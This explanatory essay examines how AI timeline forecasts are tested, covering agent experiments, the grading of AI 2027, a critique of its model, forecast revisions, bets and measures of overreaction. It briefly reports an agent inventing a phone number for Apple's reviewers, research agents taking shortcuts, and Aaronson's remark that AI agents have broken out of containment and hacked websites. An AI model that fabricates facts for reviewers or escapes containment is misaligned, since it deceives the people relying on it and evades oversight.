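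In the first experiment, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. This meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where some login details were. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 was for developing the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review.

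Both camps could find support in this result. The agent completed a real task, but it wasted money and invented a fact, as an unreliable assistant might. Kapoor and colleagues present such experiments mainly as early warnings of what AI can do under good conditions. One success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, and a few runs are not enough to rank models reliably.

### Asking agents to answer unpublished questions

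CRUX addressed the dispute more directly with an experiment on AI research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate. Because the papers weren't public, an agent couldn't look up their findings.

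Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days on each question, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one of Claude's papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, apart from one software bug that Kirgis and colleagues fixed. They ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but they abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of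 the same mistakes on one of the questions, though it overspent early instead of underspending.

Twelve collaborators had predicted the results. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, with answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. They correctly expected shortcuts but were too pessimistic about engineering, where nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Seven expected selective reporting of results, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents readily gave up attractive claims that their data didn't support.

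The forecasts make the experiment more useful, but they came from collaborators rather than from the two camps. Suppose the fast view had implied a 40% chance of success in mid-2026 and the slow view 15%. Failure would have a likelihood ratio of $0.60/0.85 \approx 0.71$ and would lower an undecided reader's credence in the fast view from 50% to 41%. Success would have raised it to 73%. Many people who expected automated research in 2027 also expected agents to fail in 2026, so the failure should count only slightly against their view.

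The graders may also have been biased, because they knew that AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and co-authored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely. They published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work, though the logs for one question had to stay private. The graders' objections were specific enough that bias probably doesn't explain both rejections, but two papers are a small sample.

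Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models, because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research. They acknowledge that their results may not clarify the larger debate. AI could greatly speed up its own development without handling open-ended questions like these, if companies can make enough progress on problems with a clear score. Either side can also explain the contrast with mathematics that year. One can say that AI succeeds where answers are easy to check, and the other that AI will succeed at research too within another model or two.

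### What would change each side's mind

Both camps ended their joint statement by promising to develop measures that would show in advance which future was coming. They didn't name a result before strong AGI that would change either camp's view, and a reader asked for one in the comments. Nobody who wrote *AI 2027* co-wrote either CRUX paper, and Kirgis and colleagues end by inviting adversarial collaborations for later experiments. For now, CRUX is a test by one side, with collaborators who hold a range of views, and the two camps have not both staked anything on its results.

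Narayanan and Kapoor named one outcome that would count against them. They agree that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. This is a real commitment, but the evidence would come too late to help anyone prepare. In their 2025 guide, they had also argued that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 shouldn't make people more sympathetic to their view, and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make people more sceptical of it. This is consistent with their theory, since they expect slow effects even from rapidly improving AI. But it also means that most news about AI models can't test their view.

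They did make one prediction that is easier to check: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events. AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2026, which casts some doubt on this prediction. But they did not outperform the superforecasters, and they were not compared with a team using such software. A contest against such a team would be a fair test, and both camps could give probabilities beforehand.

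By July 2026, Narayanan's view had changed little. In his keynote to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and explained why he wasn't worried about self-improvement. A discontinuity would make a poor test of the dispute, since the AI Futures Project expects none. Its forecast could come true through growth that is smooth from month to month but enormous over two years. The two camps would have to agree on how much change, over what period, is too fast for a normal technology.

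The AI Futures Project has moved its dates repeatedly, first later and then earlier. Its model had also assigned a low probability to the research speed-up that the group later inferred at Anthropic, so the group had come close to saying in advance what would surprise it. But those changes concerned when self-improvement would take off. The group has kept its view of what would follow, so even frequent, honest updates to a timeline may not test the theory behind it.

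Aaronson, a computer scientist, gives an example of someone whose broader view did change. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment, hacked websites together and solved major mathematical problems. He thinks those signs have now appeared, and he complains about people who respond to each one by naming a harder test. His account is a recollection rather than a dated forecast, so it can't show exactly what anyone would have agreed to at the time. Written commitments would prevent both this uncertainty and the shifting tests he complains about.

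Narayanan and Kapoor give a deeper reason for the lack of a decisive test, which is that the two sides have different cruxes. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, was surprised that they hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, which he considers the crux of the dispute. They reply that it isn't a crux for them, because the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology, and AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think year-by-year scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. When the AI Futures Project asked what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025.

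Their explanation describes the dispute convincingly, but it doesn't rule out a shared test. They concede in the same guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so achieving it must count as some evidence even to them. A more promising question is whether AI that had automated AI research would quickly master other work or would need years of new data and trial and error in each field. Tadepalli named a similar step as his main crux, and people at the CSET workshop were also divided on it.

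Researchers could start measuring this before AI research is fully automated. They could choose several jobs outside AI, record how much job-specific data each new model needs to reach a professional's standard, and ask both camps to forecast the next result. A steep fall in the data needed would support the AI Futures Project's view, and little change would support Narayanan and Kapoor's. If the data needed fell steeply but adoption was still slow, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about institutions, but not their argument about how quickly AI can learn.

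## Dated predictions, public revisions and bets

Forecasters can expose their views to refutation without an opponent's help by putting dates on their predictions, publishing grades once the dates pass, revising their forecasts on a schedule and explaining why, or betting money. These habits make mistakes harder to forget, but a forecaster who mainly wants to look good can still write vague predictions, grade them kindly or choose a flattering measure. The AI Futures Project's record since April 2025 is detailed enough to show both the benefits and the loopholes.

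### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, complained that claims about the future are often vague, so they filled their scenario with figures and dates. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025, their overall result of about 65% of the predicted pace concealed a wide spread:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
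| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | OpenAI had one by October 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI completes with 80% reliability | A rising curve | 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The last row has two results because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was well behind the curve on that graph but slightly ahead of a typical path generated by the underlying model. The first comparison is the fairer way to grade the forecast, since readers saw that curve in April 2025, but the second is better evidence of whether the model works.

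The method of averaging also matters, since it can raise the resulting pace from 65% to 84%. If the scenario put an event 24 months after publication, the event would happen after 37 months at a pace of 65% and after 29 months at 84%.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the change came from new data, but the group had also dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Dropping them is reasonable for estimating the current pace, because a target for mid-2025 reveals little about 2026, but it also removed the SWE-bench miss from the average. A group can avoid this problem by publishing two figures, one for the current pace and one that covers all the predictions it has ever made.

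The scenario did badly on how much AI would speed up software research, mostly because the AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of 2025. In replies to readers, the group said it had made the original estimate before METR published a study in which AI seemed to slow programmers down. It thought the grade was arguably too harsh. But a wrong starting estimate is also a forecasting error, and it would have misled readers who relied on the scenario.

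Predictions without numbers gave the graders more freedom. One prediction was that companies would "frequently" update their models, and one reader gave it a B or B-minus because nobody had defined the word. Another reader objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help make bioweapons was on track. The graders had cited Anthropic's tighter safeguards, but the company had said only that it could not rule out the need for them. Publishing the full spreadsheet of quantitative predictions lets outsiders do their own grading, which helps guard against a generous self-assessment.

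Companies' predictions can be even harder to grade. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to write a precise test for Anthropic's prediction before giving it about a 6% chance. The author also wished Anthropic had predicted intermediate steps, which would have let people check its view sooner. A loosely worded prediction lets a company claim success for a wide range of outcomes, as the word "possible" did in the AI Futures Project's joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

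### What a wider survey adds

Judging whether one group's errors were unusual requires comparing them with other forecasters' errors. For 2025, a survey of 421 people, run by the website AI Digest and graded by Epoch AI, provides a comparison. Its median forecasts were about right on benchmarks overall, far too low on revenue, and too high on public salience (how prominent AI would become in people's minds).

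*AI 2027* had a pattern of errors similar to the survey's. It overestimated SWE-bench scores and slightly underestimated revenue. Its scenario of rapid progress can't fully explain the SWE-bench error, since the survey's much broader group of respondents made it too.

The survey also shows how easily a forecaster can choose a flattering measure. They could cite revenue to show that people underestimate AI, or public opinion to show that people overestimate it. Even benchmarks only partly test a timeline forecast. People who expected machines to match humans at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, but Epoch AI points out that the two don't have to go together. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work can expect high scores and still have a long timeline.

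### A critic takes the model apart

Predictions can't be graded until the events happen, but anyone can check a model as soon as its authors publish the code. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal checked the model behind AI 2027's forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

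One version of the model extended the trend in the length of task AI can complete. It gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$T_0 + T_0(1-\alpha) + \dots + T_0(1-\alpha)^{n-1} = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

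This never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$, however large $n$ becomes. With the model's values of $T_0 = 4.5$ months and $\alpha = 0.1$, AI would reach tasks of infinite length within 45 months. That limit would hold whether today's AI could handle tasks of 15 minutes or a billionth of a second, and however long a task a superhuman coder had to manage.

The model also included no uncertainty in the 10% figure. Changing it to 5% would put the limit at 90 months, so an unmeasured number could shift the result by years. Titotal accepted that a curve can be useful for a while even if it eventually stops fitting, but found little evidence for this one.

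AI Futures Project conceded several mistakes but rejected most of the criticism in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published later that year. Fixing one bug, in the code for how AI speeds up research, delayed the median arrival date of a superhuman coder by nine months. With all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the group's own, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. These figures use Lifland's assumptions. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500 under a programme that rewarded people for finding errors.

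It kept the accelerating curve and concluded that the curve should have had more weight. It argued that an AI better than people at everything would have no upper limit on the length of task it could do, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. This argument supports some acceleration but doesn't establish whether each doubling should take 10% less time or 2% less.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish such a model. Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The group replied that people can't avoid acting on some timeline. For example, someone who starts law school is implicitly betting that legal careers will last long enough to repay the cost.

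The critique clearly improved the model's code and description, but it may not have improved the forecast. If AI able to replace a company's best researchers arrives in 2027, as the group now expects, the faulty model's median will have been more accurate than the corrected one. This can happen when one error offsets another that nobody has noticed. Lifland had allowed for undiscovered errors by setting his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than his model's. In December 2025 he thought this adjustment had worked well, but evidence from 2026 has made it look less wise.

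### Later, then earlier

The group's forecasts moved both earlier and later, and comparing them takes some care because the milestone changed. The table uses two milestones. An automated coder is an AI so capable that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and the group's later updates.

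| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
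| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved by about a year and a half in three months, and according to the April update, the medians for top-expert-dominating AI moved by a similar amount. His December 2030 and mid-2028 dates refer to different milestones, so the gap between them overstates the change.

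Several newspaper articles made a related mistake when they compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with a newer median, which exaggerated the delay. When the scenario came out, 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but his median was already 2028. *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that the group had kept the scenario in 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change". Having two dates could also let a forecaster claim to be right either way, by citing the scenario if the AI arrives early and the median if it arrives late. The group had disclosed both dates, though it admits that it didn't report its old medians very prominently.

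Published reasons let readers see whether a revision comes from new evidence about AI or from changes to the forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier forecast, and attributed the delay more to better modelling than to new evidence. The main change was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. The later dates were therefore only weak evidence that AI progress had slowed.

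AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) bases its revisions on both data and judgment. New models had continued the fast trend in the length of coding tasks AI could complete, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to manage from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Outsiders can check the doubling time against data, but they have no similar way to check how much Opus 4.6 should have changed his estimate.

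A revision schedule also helps because it makes forecasters reconsider even when nothing dramatic has happened. Someone who updates only after a striking new model will tend to miss the evidence from months without one. The group planned to revise its forecasts every quarter, but its second update of 2026 slipped to August, and the next came in November, soon after METR's report.

### The November 2026 revision

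In August, the group forecast the arrival of an automated coder in three ways, based on the length of coding tasks, the speed-up AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust. At that point, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

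The August agreement turned out to be weak evidence, because forecasters who choose the inputs for three methods can bring the same expectations to each, even if they try not to look at the results. For November, Lifland and colleagues again used several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave a median in July or September 2027, while extending the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Most of these methods drew on Anthropic's recent progress, so they were far from independent.

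The estimate behind the revision was uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold increase in Anthropic's pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but described that figure as a guess.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which matches the group's figure. The same calculation gives less than 1.1 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.5 at the top. A speed-up of 1.1 would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

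The new forecast has another loophole, because it applies only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. The August forecasts similarly assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. It is sensible to separate technical limits from political choices, but AI companies' leaders are now discussing a slowdown. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, people may argue about whether development was deliberately slowed. The group could prevent this by stating now which laws, agreements or delays would count as a slowdown.

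### Bets

Bets force people to settle such details, because both sides have something to lose from a vague answer. They also reveal something about probabilities. Somebody who risks $a$ dollars to win $b$ breaks even if their chance of winning is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

In March 2025, Daniel Litt gave the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1 that AI would not, by 2030, autonomously write a mathematics paper comparable to the best of 2025 at a cost similar to a human expert's. Litt could expect a profit only if AI's chance of doing so was below 25%, so the bet implies that he put the chance below 25% and Besiroglu put it above. Their estimates could have been 24% and 26%, or 2% and 90%.

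Because Litt was also the judge, his concession in 2026, years before the deadline, is more convincing than a verdict in his own favour would have been. His loss is evidence that he underestimated AI in mathematics, though a well-calibrated bettor would lose a bet at those odds up to a quarter of the time.

A further problem with bets on catastrophe is that someone who correctly predicted the end of the world couldn't collect. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan solved this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, $100 in advance. Under the bet, which is still open, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

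Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to gain from the bet if he thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 50%. But the bet is also a 13-year loan of $100, repaid as $200, at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and a person who wanted a loan at that rate might accept without fearing AI at all. Small bets have a similar weakness, because people may make them for publicity or fun. We can't infer much about the bettors' beliefs from the odds unless the stakes matter to both sides.

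### Whether forecasters change their minds too much

A forecaster who moves from 2027 to 2030 and back may look inconsistent, but good forecasters change their minds when the evidence changes. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) developed a test for excessive movement in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. It compares how far a probability moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes:

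$$\text{movement} = \sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2$$

$$\text{reduction in uncertainty} = p_{\text{first}}(1-p_{\text{first}}) - p_{\text{last}}(1-p_{\text{last}})$$

Uncertainty, measured as $p(1-p)$, is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected squared change in probability equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This follows from the rule, used earlier for cruxes, that today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible ones. Under that rule, both equal the average of tomorrow's squared probability, minus the square of today's.

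Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 70%, then to 40%, then to 60%. The movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.17$. Uncertainty, measured as $p(1-p)$, has fallen by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24, so these large revisions appear to reflect very little learning.

Yet a perfectly rational forecaster could follow this path. For example, three pieces of news might arrive, each equally likely to be good or bad. The first would move the forecast 20 points up or down, the second 30 and the third 20. A forecast that reached 0% or 100% would stay there.

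| What happens | Chance | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast reaches 0% or 100% after the second piece of news | 50% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| It ends at 40% or 60% | 25% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| It ends at 20% or 80% | 25% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The path from 50% to 60% belongs to the second row. Its excess movement is bad luck, which the lucky forecasts in the first row offset. If a forecaster averaged 0.17 of movement and 0.01 of reduction over a hundred independent questions, overreaction would be a much better explanation than luck. An average movement well below the average reduction would suggest underreaction. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 90% in four equal steps has a movement of only 0.04 and a reduction of 0.16. If this happens regularly, the forecaster should have moved faster at the start.

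The test requires the probability of a fixed event, such as an automated coder before 2029, and can't use medians directly, because a median can legitimately move later as time passes without the event. If AI has the same chance of arriving every month, a median that is three years away will still be three years away after a year without AI. Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI moved three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026, and this effect could explain about one of those years. The rest must have come from new evidence, better modelling or a change of judgment.

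Averaging over many AI forecasters wouldn't solve the problem, because they tend to revise their forecasts in the same direction at the same time. Wiblin (2026) describes how short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and how opinion swung back toward longer timelines later that year. The forecasts of a hundred people who followed the same news are closer to one independent series of revisions than to a hundred.

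Unsteady answers can also look like overreaction. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster compared their own medians with the group's, soon corrected the comparison and admitted that their views weren't "that stable on reflection". If someone's stated probability varies randomly by about five points, each revision adds around 0.005 to the movement, or 0.06 over twelve revisions, even without any news. Researchers could measure this noise by asking people for the same forecast twice in one week, then subtract it before judging whether anyone overreacted.
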